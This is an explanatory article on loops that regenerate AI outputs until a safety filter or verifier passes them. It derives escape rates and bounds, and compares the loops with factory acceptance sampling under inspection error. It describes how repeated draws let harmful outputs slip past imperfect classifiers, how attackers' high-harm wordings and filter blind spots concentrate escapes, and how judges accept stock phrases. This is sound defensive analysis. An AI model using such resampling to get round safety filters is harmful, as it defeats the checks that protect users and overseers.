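# Regenerating AI outputs until a filter passes them: what gets through, and how to bound it

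## How a regenerate-until-pass loop works

In a regenerate-until-pass loop, an AI system generates an output, checks it with a filter, and generates another whenever the check fails. Programmers use such loops to get working code from a language model, which writes a program and tries again if the program fails a set of tests. Chatbot operators can use them to keep dangerous or abusive text from reaching a user. Researchers usually call the procedure resampling or rejection sampling, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines as sampling repeatedly until a checker accepts a solution. According to *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), the procedure is appealing because a system could in principle regenerate indefinitely until one attempt is right.

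### Why the same request gives different outputs

Regenerating makes sense only if the second output can differ from the first. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should give the same output every time.

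In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause is the load on the server, which changes how many users' requests are processed together in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Commercial services vary widely in how consistently they repeat an answer.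 In a test in *The Great Pretender* (2026), with ten repeats of each prompt at temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exact matches 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

Repeated draws can differ in harm as well as in wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Some did so even at temperature 0, though part of that variation came from the labelling model rather than the answers.

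In 20 draws, one of Larsen's prompts, a request for copyrighted content, got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Because the responses varied, the request is better described by its harmful share than as simply safe or unsafe for the model. The harmful share, h, is the probability that one unfiltered draw for a given request is harmful, wrong or otherwise defective. Here h is about 35% if only full compliance counts as harm, and about 90% if partial answers count too. Both estimates are rough, since 20 draws are few and Larsen's came from four different temperatures. Most prompts got the same label all 20 times, usually a refusal, so h differs enormously between requests, and a single trial may mislead. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single draw agreed with the verdict from the full set 92.5% of the time.

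### What an output filter is

An output filter is anything that takes an output and returns pass or fail. The simplest kind is a rule, such as a short list of forbidden words. In an example from *OnFail Actions*, a documentation page for Guardrails AI's toolkit for adding checks to language models, the output "damn you!" fails because "damn" is on the list.

A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into categories, here safe and unsafe. Many companies and laboratories now publish such classifiers, called guardrail models, and *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them. For code, the usual filter is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A second language model can also be the filter. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the checking model received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned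 through them, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

Stroebl and colleagues separate oracle verifiers from imperfect ones. Their example of an oracle is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal mathematical proof. Any proof it accepts is correct. It may still reject a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but the only consequence is another attempt. Few domains have such a checker. Unit tests cover only some inputs, and a language model acting as judge can be wrong, so in coding and in most reasoning tasks a wrong output can pass.

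Guardrail models are imperfect too. Wu and colleagues scored the ones they tested by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a classifier misses unsafe text or flags safe text. The best of the 18 scored 86 on final responses. The score can depend heavily on the kind of text being filtered. WildGuard, for example, scored 86 on users' prompts but only 60 on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. We can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from missed harm, because F1 combines both kinds of mistake. If missed harm did cause the drop, the filter has a blind spot, meaning a kind of harmful output or a kind of request for which it lets through an unusually large share of the harm.

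### What a system can do when the check fails

The simplest response to a failed check is to refuse, releasing either nothing or a fixed message. The system can also repair the output. In the toolkit from Guardrails AI, a "fix" setting deletes the offending word and releases the rest. Another setting logs the failure but releases the output unchanged.

A system can also recheck an output by testing it again, with the same filter or a different one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a recheck that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange between user and model and sends whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic reached the second classifier. The first classifier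 can therefore flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users much, and the final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. A recheck limited to outputs that have already failed once lets through harmless outputs that were flagged by mistake, but it also gives harmful outputs a second chance to pass.

A redraw discards the failed output and generates a new one, which is again harmful with probability h if nothing else has changed. A recheck gathers more evidence about whether the same output is harmful, but doesn't change the output. Systems can combine the two. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2024), several checkers examine each response, and the system replaces any rejected response with a new one.

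A request might never yield an output that passes, so most real loops cap the number of draws per request at some number K. A cautious system abstains when it reaches the cap, releasing either nothing or a fixed refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a similar commercial arrangement. When a safety classifier declines a request, the developer can let the refusal stand or have the same request sent to another model. The developer can name up to three fallback models, for at most four attempts in total. If every model declines, the system returns the last refusal.

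That arrangement differs from a plain loop because each attempt uses a different model, with safeguards that Anthropic sets for each model individually. The share of harmful outputs and the filter's reliability can therefore change from one attempt to the next. The classifier can also decline before the model has produced any text, in which case it has assessed only the request. For about an hour after a fallback, the service sends later turns of the conversation straight to the model that answered, because the first model would predictably decline again. Retrying the same model would gain little when its failure is that predictable.

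Other loops cap the number of attempts but never abstain. Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts per problem and kept the last one if the checker accepted none. DSPy, a programming library for language models, has a function that runs a model up to a chosen number of times and returns the first output whose score reaches a threshold, or the highest-scoring output if none does. Both designs release some outputs that failed the check. If such an output is harmful, an audit should count it separately from harmful outputs that the filter missed, because the system released it after the filter had rejected it.

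In another variant, the new prompt includes the filter's error message, so the next output is drawn from a different distribution. The "reask" setting in Guardrails AI's toolkit works this way.

### Two errors and two escape rates

Suppose a system generates 1,000 outputs for a difficult request, 40% of them harmful, and runs each output through a filter once. These numbers are invented, but the definitions that follow apply to any filter.

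| | Filter passes | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful outputs | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Harmless outputs | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| All outputs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, m, is the probability that the filter passes a harmful output: 20 out of 400, or 5%. The false alarm rate is the probability that it rejects a harmless one: 120 out of 600, or 20%. One minus the false alarm rate is the harmless pass rate, g, here 80%. The pass rate, s, is the probability that a draw passes whatever its nature, and it adds up the two ways of passing:

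s = hm + (1 − h)g = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.5

An escape is a harmful output that the filter passes and the system releases. Suppose each of the 1,000 draws answers a separate request of this sort, and the system refuses whenever the check fails. There are then 20 escapes, and the escape rate can sensibly be calculated per request or per released output. The rate per request is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, which counts the 500 requests that ended without an answer. The rate per released output is 20 out of 500, or 4%.

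An operator estimating how much harm a given volume of traffic will cause needs the rate per request, while someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate per released output. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this second rate selective risk, in systems that may decline to classify a case. Selective risk counts errors only among accepted predictions, and the paper's example of its use is telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong.

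The rate per request and the rate per released output can differ. If the filter's false alarm rate on harmless outputs rises from 20% to 50% and nothing else changes, the filter passes 300 harmless outputs instead of 480. The 20 escapes remain, so the rate per request stays at 2%, but the rate per released output rises from 4% (20 in 500) to about 6% (20 in 320). The two rates are equal if every request ends with a released output.

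### "False positive" and "false negative"

Published work rarely uses the terms "miss rate" and "false alarm rate", and the usual alternatives are easy to misread because a miss can be called either a false positive or a false negative. Lu and colleagues define a verifier's false positive rate as the probability that it accepts a wrong solution, and Stroebl and colleagues also use "false positive" for a wrong solution that passes. Wu and colleagues, who study harm detection, use "false negative" for unsafe content that a guardrail model classifies as safe. The names differ because a verifier's positives are the answers it accepts as correct, while a harm detector's positives are the content it flags as harmful.

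A reader also can't tell from the type of paper how it uses "false positive" and "false negative". *When Verification Fails* (2026) is about language models that check solutions, yet when a verifier accepts a wrong solution, the paper counts that as a false negative. It also counts a "lucky catch", where the verifier rejects a wrong solution for an invalid reason, as a false positive. In a loop, that rejection would be a success because the wrong output doesn't get through.

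Sometimes the denominator is unclear as well. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes "Residual Risk (False Negatives)" in words as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. Read literally, that is hm, or 2% in the table above. But the formula beneath it gives the probability of acceptance given that the content is harmful, which is m, or 5%. If the harmful share were one in a thousand, the two readings would differ by a factor of a thousand.

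### The question about redrawing

In the example with 1,000 requests, half of the users got nothing, and 120 of them lost a harmless answer to a false alarm. Redrawing is the obvious remedy. Each redraw gives these users another chance of an answer, but it may also produce a harmful output that the filter misses. If h, m and g stay fixed from one draw to the next, they and the cap are enough to calculate both the chance of getting an answer and the chance that the answer is harmful. Whether they do stay fixed depends on the system.

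Statisticians first studied escaped defects in factories, in a branch of statistics called acceptance sampling. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularized the method, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The test is meant to decide what to do with the batch, not to estimate its quality.

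## A worked example: how redrawing changes what gets through

Suppose the system in the 1,000-request example draws a new output for each of the 500 users who got no answer, and 40% of the new outputs are again harmful. The filter passes 240 harmless outputs and 10 harmful ones, leaving 250 users without an answer. A third draw for those users adds 120 harmless answers and 5 harmful ones. After three draws, 840 users have a harmless answer, up from 480 after one draw, and 35 have a harmful one, up from 20.

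Redrawing raises the escape rate per request from 2% to 3.5%. The rate per released output stays at 4% (20 in 500 before, 35 in 875 after). So when requests are all of one kind, redrawing releases more answers of the same quality. Real traffic mixes many kinds of requests, and redrawing can then change the quality too.

### The escape rate with a cap

For an output to escape at the third attempt, the filter must reject the first two outputs and then pass a harmful one. Each rejection has probability 1 − s, and a draw that is both harmful and passed has probability hm, so the chance is (1 − s)²hm. The same reasoning works for any attempt. Adding up all attempts from the first to the Kth gives a geometric sum:

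escape rate per request = hm + hm(1 − s) + … + hm(1 − s)^(K−1) = (hm/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K)

With one draw, this is hm, the rate for a system that refuses whenever the check fails. As K grows, it approaches hm/s. The factor 1 − (1 − s)^K is the chance that some draw passes within the cap, so the escape rate per released output is hm/s regardless of the cap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the equivalent formula for correct outputs.

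The escape rate is the average number of draws per request times hm, the chance that each draw ends in an escape. A loop with cap K makes (1 − (1 − s)^K)/s draws per request on average. In the example, a cap of three means 1.75 draws on average, and 1.75 times 2% is 3.5%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* for long calculations in which a loop checks each step before the next begins. Extra retries make a step less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't make an accepted step more reliable. Errors then accumulate along the chain. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, no later step can repair an earlier mistake, and the whole calculation must be right 95% of the time. By their result, at most about 0.05% of the accepted outputs at each step may be wrong, however many retries are allowed.

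This example assumes that draws for the same request are independent, that h, m and g stay fixed, and that the system abstains when it reaches the cap. Iyengar also assumes independence and warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers would violate that assumption.

Redrawing can't remove an escape (a wrong output that passes the filter), because the loop stops as soon as an output passes. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, the same 72 programming tasks. The filter used simple public checks, and stricter hidden tests later showed which programs worked. At the first attempt, the filter passed 17 wrong programs from Ornith and 9 from Gemma, and the system kept them all. Even if every redraw had produced a correct program, Ornith could have solved at most 55 of the 72 tasks and Gemma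 63.

If m is no larger than g, even unlimited redraws can't make a request yield a harmful answer more often than it would with no filter. The pass rate s is a weighted average of m and g, so s is at least m, and the limit hm/s is at most h. This bound is reassuring in the example, where the limit is 4% and h is 40%, but it offers little protection for a request with h near 1.

### An invented pool of requests

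This pool of requests is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any traffic that mixes ordinary requests with a few high-harm ones. Ordinary requests make up 98% of the pool, and one in a thousand of their outputs is harmful (h = 0.001). High-harm requests make up the other 2%, and nearly all of their outputs are harmful (h = 0.99), perhaps because the user has found a wording that defeats the model's safety training. The filter works equally well on both kinds, with m = 0.1 and g = 0.98.

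A miss rate of 10% is within the range researchers have measured. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of math problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites a specialized scoring model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The two sorts of request fare very differently in the loop. An ordinary request passes with probability 0.979, so it rarely needs a second draw. A high-harm request has a pass rate of

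s = 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.1088

and would need about nine draws on average if the system never gave up. Of the outputs that pass on such a request, 0.099/0.1088, or 91%, are harmful. On an ordinary request the figure is 0.01%.

With a single draw, the escape rate for the whole pool is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.099, or 0.21% of requests. With a cap of three draws it is 0.54%, and with no cap it is 1.83%. Without any filter, 2.08% of requests would get a harmful answer. The same filter removes 90% of harmful answers when the system draws once, 74% when it draws up to three times, and 12% when it draws until something passes.

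An operator who knew only the averages would miss this. The average harmful share in the pool is 2.08%. Applying the formula to that average, as if every request were alike, gives a limit of 0.22%, less than an eighth of the true limit. The formula holds for one request at a time, so an operator with mixed traffic should compute the rate for each type of request and then average the results.

### Harm by the attempt at which the output passed

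The next table shows the results of running 100,000 requests from the pool through a loop without a cap, with the released outputs grouped by the attempt on which they passed.

| Attempt at which the output passed | Outputs released | Escapes | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 96,171 | 208 | 0.2% |
| Second | 2,197 | 177 | 8% |
| Third | 215 | 157 | 73% |
| Fourth or later | 1,417 | 1,288 | 91% |
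| All | 100,000 | 1,830 | 1.8% |

Outputs that passed at the fourth attempt or later make up 1.4% of releases but about 70% of the escapes, so auditors have good reason to sample them separately.

The mix of requests still in the loop changes from one attempt to the next, although the model and the filter get no worse. At the start, 2% of requests are high-harm. The filter rejects the first output for 2% of ordinary requests and 89% of high-harm ones, so after one rejection 47% of the remaining requests are high-harm. After two rejections, 97% are. From then on, almost all the requests in the loop are ones for which 91% of passing outputs are harmful, which is the figure in the last row of the table.

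Most of the extra harmless answers come from the second draw, while most of the extra escapes come from later ones. For the same 100,000 requests, the second draw adds about 2,000 harmless answers and 177 escapes. The third adds fewer than 60 harmless answers and 157 escapes. All draws from the fourth on add about 130 harmless answers and nearly 1,300 escapes. In this pool, a cap of two draws would keep almost all the benefit, but even the second draw adds one escape for every eleven harmless answers, which may be too many if the harm is serious.

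How quickly the share of wrong outputs rises with each attempt depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues built a similar model with easy and hard programming tasks, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total. The language model solved them 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The filter passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the arithmetic behind the table shows that 16% of the programs that pass at the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% at the second and 58% at the third. The share starts far higher than in the invented pool and levels off earlier, at 63%, because the language model sometimes solves the hard tasks.

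Direct measurements are scarcer. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a filter passed those whose final answer matched a reference. They sorted the problems by how many attempts a pass had taken, and three mathematicians with PhDs judged 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing the group. The mathematicians judged 28% of the passing solutions wrong where the first two attempts had given one pass and one failure, 35% where the first pass had come at the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it had come at the fifth to eighth.

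With 100 solutions in each group, the gap between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% almost certainly isn't. The cause is less certain. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong solutions rises with each further attempt if the miss rate is the same for every problem and all levels of ability are equally likely at the start. Their human judgements fit that explanation, but would also fit one in which the filter misses more errors on hard problems, for instance because a response can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, as several of the paper's examples do.

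In Rykhtik's counts, passing programs were wrong more often after the first attempt for Ornith, but not for Gemma. On the tasks where Ornith's first program failed the check, 8 of the 15 later programs that passed were wrong, compared with 17 of the 54 that passed at the first attempt. For Gemma, the figures were 2 of 13 and 9 of 49. These counts are small, and they mix fresh redraws with repairs of the rejected program.

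### Why escapes drift toward blind spots

The harm that gets through a redrawing loop differs from the harm the model produces, and tends to concentrate in the outputs and requests that the filter handles badly. Part of this difference would occur even with a single draw, though redrawing is often blamed for all of it.

Suppose that for one request, 9% of draws contain a kind of harm that the filter rarely misses (m = 0.01), and 1% contain a kind that it usually misses (m = 0.8). The other 90% are harmless and pass with probability 0.98.

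| | Share of draws | Escapes per request, one draw | Escapes per request, no cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm the filter catches | 9% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Harm in the blind spot | 1% | 0.80% | 0.90% |
| All harm | 10% | 0.89% | 1.00% |

The blind spot accounts for a tenth of the harmful draws but nine-tenths of those that get through the filter after a single pass. Bad responses that the checkers approve more often are overrepresented among the outputs released, and *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework* allows for this when it predicts failure rates.

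Independent redraws then raise the total harm that escapes without changing the mix. Each draw has a 0.0009 chance of letting through the harm that the filter usually catches and a 0.008 chance of letting through the blind-spot harm. The loop multiplies both by the same average number of draws, so their ratio is the same for every cap. Requiring every passing output to pass a second check would make escapes rarer, but almost all of them would come from the blind spot. If the second check had the same miss rates and erred independently of the first, the harm that the filter usually catches would fall to about 0.001% of requests, and the blind-spot harm only to 0.64%.

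A miss rate of 0.8 can occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of a solution, Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, accepted them 80.6% of the time on average. The review lists averages for four judges, and the lowest was 6.0%.

Redrawing can change the mix of escapes when requests have different pass rates, because requests with lower pass rates get more draws on average. If two groups of requests contribute equally many escapes when the system draws once, but one has a pass rate of 98% and the other 10%, the second contributes nearly ten times as many as the first when there is no cap on draws. In the invented pool, high-harm requests are 2% of the traffic but take up about 15% of all draws without a cap.

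*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies the related problem of how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many mathematics, coding and proof tasks. Each failed attempt at a task lowers the estimated chance that the next will succeed, but a system that cycles through all the unsolved tasks keeps spending attempts on the hopeless ones. On the hardest set of tasks, Bae raised the share solved from 14% to 27% by using a related model's past results to choose which tasks got more attempts. The gain persisted with a filter that rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost vanished with one that accepted 5% of wrong answers.

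If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts and the filter passes all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, nearly half of the answers that pass are wrong. Rejecting a correct answer would lead to another attempt, whereas passing a wrong one ends the search.

Requests with low pass rates aren't always the ones where the filter is weakest. Consider three requests with h = 0.99 and g = 0.98 that differ only in the miss rate. With m = 0.8, the escape rate rises from 79% with one draw to 99% without a cap, an increase of a quarter. With m = 0.1, it rises from 9.9% to 91%. With m = 0.01, it rises from 1% to 50%, about fifty times as much. Redrawing therefore multiplies the escape rate most on requests where the filter catches most of the harmful outputs, because each catch triggers another draw. The extra draws shift escapes toward the requests on which the model behaves worst. Whether the filter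 also misses the most on those requests depends on the traffic.

A retry that uses feedback is not an independent draw, so the mix of harm can change even within one request. The effect on quality can also be unpredictable. In Rykhtik's results for Ornith, after 18 rejections, fresh redraws gave 6 correct programs and repairs guided by the filter's feedback gave 1. For Gemma, after 23 rejections, redraws gave 5 and repairs gave 6.

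### Two bounds for a loop that abstains

An operator seldom knows h for each request, so the exact formula is of limited use. Two simpler bounds need less information. Both apply to a loop that makes at most K draws and abstains if none passes.

The first bound is that the escape rate is at most K times the one-draw escape rate. If the system made all K draws in advance and filtered each one, the real loop would release the first output that passed. For that output to be harmful, at least one of the K draws must be harmful and pass the filter. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate draws, which is K times the one-draw rate. Averaging over requests preserves the inequality, so the bound holds for a whole pool of requests even if they haven't been sorted by kind.

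This argument requires only that each draw have the same chance as the first of being both harmful and passed. The draws needn't be independent. Iyengar uses the same reasoning to bound how far a loop with an imperfect filter can fall short of one whose filter never passes a wrong answer.

The second bound is that, for a single request with independent draws, the escape rate is at most 1 − (1 − m)^K. If we again imagine that all K draws are made in advance, the chance that none of them is both harmful and passed is (1 − hm)^K, so the escape rate is at most 1 − (1 − hm)^K. Since h can't exceed 1, replacing hm with m can't lower this bound. The escape rate equals 1 − (1 − m)^K when h = 1, meaning that every output the model produces for the request is harmful.

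Usually m is no larger than g. The proof doesn't depend on that, but a filter with m larger than g would be worse than none, because the outputs it passed would be harmful more often than unfiltered ones. The bound is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the model. It covers the worst request an attacker could find, provided m is the miss rate for that request.

For the invented pool, the bounds compare with the true rates as follows.

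| Cap | Escapes per request, whole pool | K times the one-draw rate | Escapes on a high-harm request | 1 − (1 − m)^K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.21% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 0.62% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.81% | 1.04% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 1.25% | 2.08% | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| None | 1.83% | no bound | 91.0% | 100% |

At a cap of ten, the bound of K times the one-draw rate reaches 2.08%, the rate of harm with no filter. If the filter's miss rate m is the same for all requests, one draw lets through a fraction m of the unfiltered harm, so the bound becomes useless once K reaches 1/m. With a filter that misses 1% of harm, the bound would stay informative up to a cap of about 100.

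This bound also depends on the traffic the operator used to measure the one-draw rate. If attackers shared a successful wording and high-harm requests rose from 2% to 20% of the pool, the one-draw rate would rise from 0.21% to about 2%, and any bound computed beforehand would be far too low. The bound is also an average over the pool, so it doesn't limit the success rate of each request. With a cap of three draws, the bound for the pool is 0.62%, but an attacker with a high-harm request succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

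The bound 1 − (1 − m)^K, by contrast, is close to the true rate for high-harm requests but far too high for ordinary ones. With a cap of three draws, the bound for an ordinary request is 27%, while the true rate is 0.01%. The bound also becomes uninformative as K grows, and this happens faster with a poor filter. In a blind spot with m = 0.8, it is 80% for one draw and 96% for two. If an operator uses an average miss rate of 0.1 for a request in that blind spot, the calculated limit for two draws is 19%, but the true rate can be much higher.

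Both bounds fail for a loop that releases its last output when it reaches the cap, as both Rykhtik's loop and Lu and colleagues' did. In the invented pool with a cap of three, such a loop would release a rejected harmful output on a further 1.4% of requests, more than two and a half times the number of escapes.

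## Factory inspection with imperfect tests

The two bounds for capped loops limit escapes per request. Neither limits the share of harmful outputs among those the system releases, which can approach 100% for the worst requests. Buyers of manufactured goods faced a similar problem in the 1920s. They wanted a ceiling on the long-run share of defective parts they received, without knowing how bad the next delivery might be. Dodge and Romig, who popularized acceptance sampling, designed a scheme with such a ceiling at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Their proof assumes that the test never misses a defect, and the ceiling can disappear if it does.

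### Sampling first, then screening

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. Their later *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains ready-made plans for factory use. In the simplest plan, an inspector tests a random sample of n pieces from a lot, a batch of similar pieces offered for acceptance together. If the sample contains no more than c defective pieces, the inspector accepts the lot without testing the rest. If it contains more, the inspector screens the lot by testing every remaining piece. Either way, the factory repairs or replaces every defective piece found.

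A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the probability that a lot passes at the sampling stage, for each possible share p of defective pieces. One of Dodge and Romig's examples, for lots of 1,000 pieces, has n = 170 and c = 2. A lot that is 3% defective passes with probability 10%, which they call the consumer's risk. At the factory's usual defect rate of 0.45%, a lot passes with probability 95.8%, and the other 4.2% is the producer's risk. At that usual rate, the inspector tests an average of 205 pieces per lot, fewer than under any other plan with the same consumer's risk. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, so the plan separates good lots from bad ones more sharply, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains, but only testing every piece would separate them perfectly.

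### Why very bad lots leave clean

The calculation is easiest for a large lot when the plan allows no defects in the sample (c = 0). The lot passes only if all n sampled pieces are good, which has probability (1 − p)^n. A lot that passes leaves with a share of about p still defective, and a lot that fails leaves with no defects because the inspector has screened it. In the long run,

outgoing defect rate = p(1 − p)^n

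With a sample of 100, the scheme gives these results.

| Defective pieces coming in | Chance that the sample passes | Defective pieces going out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.37% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

Lots that are 10% defective leave inspection far cleaner than lots that are 0.5% defective, because almost all of the worse lots fail and are screened. The most defects get through when quality is mediocre, because many of those lots pass.

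The peak is where the derivative of p(1 − p)^n is zero, at p = 1/(n + 1). The maximum there is about 1/(en), where e is 2.718, or roughly 0.37/n. For n = 100 it is 0.37%. Dodge and Romig call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, or AOQL. Their general formula is y(1/n − 1/N), where N is the lot size and y depends on how many defects the plan allows in the sample. The value of y is 0.3679 if the plan allows no defects, 0.8408 if it allows one and 1.372 if it allows two. A plan that samples 145 pieces from lots of 1,000 and allows one defect has an AOQL of 0.50%.

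A buyer can rely on this limit without knowing anything about the supplier. It also holds if quality varies from lot to lot, since an average of numbers that are all at most 0.37% is at most 0.37%. But it limits only the long-run average, so it doesn't protect the buyer of any particular lot. With n = 100 and no defects allowed, a lot that is 2% defective has a 13% chance of passing, and if it passes, it is still almost 2% defective.

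Dodge and Romig reported that the outgoing rate in factories rarely exceeded half the AOQL. Screening was expensive, so a run of failed lots gave managers a strong reason to find and fix the fault in the manufacturing process. The operator of a loop that redraws automatically has less reason to look for a fault, because each rejection requires only one more draw.

### An inspector who misses defects

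Dodge and Romig explicitly assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect and that every replacement is good. The standards organization ASTM likewise treats lots that fail the sample as "completely cleared of defectives" in its standard E1994.

Researchers began to drop the assumption of flawless inspection around 1970. Ayoub and colleagues published a formula for outgoing quality under inspection error in 1970, according to the literature review in Duffuaa and Khan's *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures* (2005). Collins and colleagues followed in 1973 with versions for schemes that replace rejected pieces and schemes that only remove them. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, argued that assuming flawless inspection ignored considerable evidence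 that most inspections are prone to error.

Suppose the inspector misses 10% of defective pieces (m = 0.1) and never raises a false alarm. The outgoing defect rate then depends on where the replacements come from. They might come from a stock of pieces known to be good, or from the same production line, with the inspector taking new pieces until one passes the same imperfect test. The next table compares both arrangements to flawless inspection, again for large lots, a sample of 100 and no defects allowed.

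| Defective pieces coming in | Outgoing, flawless test | Outgoing, m = 10%, good replacements | Outgoing, m = 10%, replacements pass the same test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.55% | 0.57% |
| 10% | 0.0003% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 9.0% | 47% |
| 99% | 0% | 9.9% | 91% |

When about 1% of the incoming pieces are defective, an inspector who misses a tenth of the defects adds little to the outgoing defect rate, because most outgoing defects are uninspected pieces in lots that passed the sample. As lots get very bad, the outgoing rate climbs towards the 10% miss rate, because screening removes only 90% of the defects, here assumed to be replaced with good pieces. The outgoing rate still has a limit, but it is 27 times the AOQL of 0.37%.

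If replacements only have to pass the same test, the outgoing defective share has no limit below 100%. Every piece in a screened lot comes from a regenerate-until-pass loop, so the defective share is pm/(pm + (1 − p)g), which is hm/s with p in place of h. If every incoming piece is defective, every outgoing piece is a defect that the inspector missed. Lowering m delays the rise but doesn't prevent it. With m = 0.001, the outgoing rate is 9% when 99% of the incoming pieces are defective and 50% when 99.9% are. A cap on draws would reduce the number of escapes, but if every draw is harmful, every released output is still harmful.

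*Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) uses a formula for outgoing quality from Collins and colleagues that also reduces to pm/s when every lot fails the sample. Khan and Duffuaa applied it to lots of 4,000 pieces, with a sample of 150 and five defects allowed. At the highest incoming defect rate they plotted, 12%, nearly every lot fails. Almost none of the shipped pieces would then be defective if the inspector made no errors, but about 2% would be if the inspector missed 15% of defects.

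In the same calculations, a 1% false alarm rate lowered the outgoing defect rate, because false alarms in the sample send more lots to be screened. But in a regenerate-until-pass loop, false alarms raise the harmful share of released outputs, just as they raise the defective share in factories that test every item and discard the rejects. In one of Duffuaa and Khan's simulations of such a factory, doubling the rate at which inspectors scrapped good parts, from 5% to 10%, raised the defective share of accepted components from 0.64% to 0.68%.

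Dodge and Romig's scheme also differs in that the inspector stops trusting untested pieces once a sample fails. A plain loop accepts the next draw on the same terms as the first, even though repeated rejections suggest a high-harm request, as they did in the invented pool. A loop that abstains after two rejections uses that evidence, but it then releases nothing, whereas a factory would release the screened lot.

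### Testing the same item again

An item that fails an imperfect test might still be good, and testing it again costs less than making a new one. *The effect of testing errors on a repetitive testing process* (2012) describes repeated tests as fairly common in the final stage of computer chip manufacturing. In *Repetitive Testing Strategies When the Testing Process Is Imperfect* (1998), Ding, Greenberg and Matsuo asked whether a manufacturer should retest the items that failed, to avoid scrapping good ones, or the items that passed, to catch more bad ones. They related the choice to the accuracy and capacity of the equipment, the quality of incoming items and the quality required of outgoing ones. Greenberg and Lynne Stokes had already studied the subject in *Repetitive Testing in the Presence of Inspection Errors* (1995).

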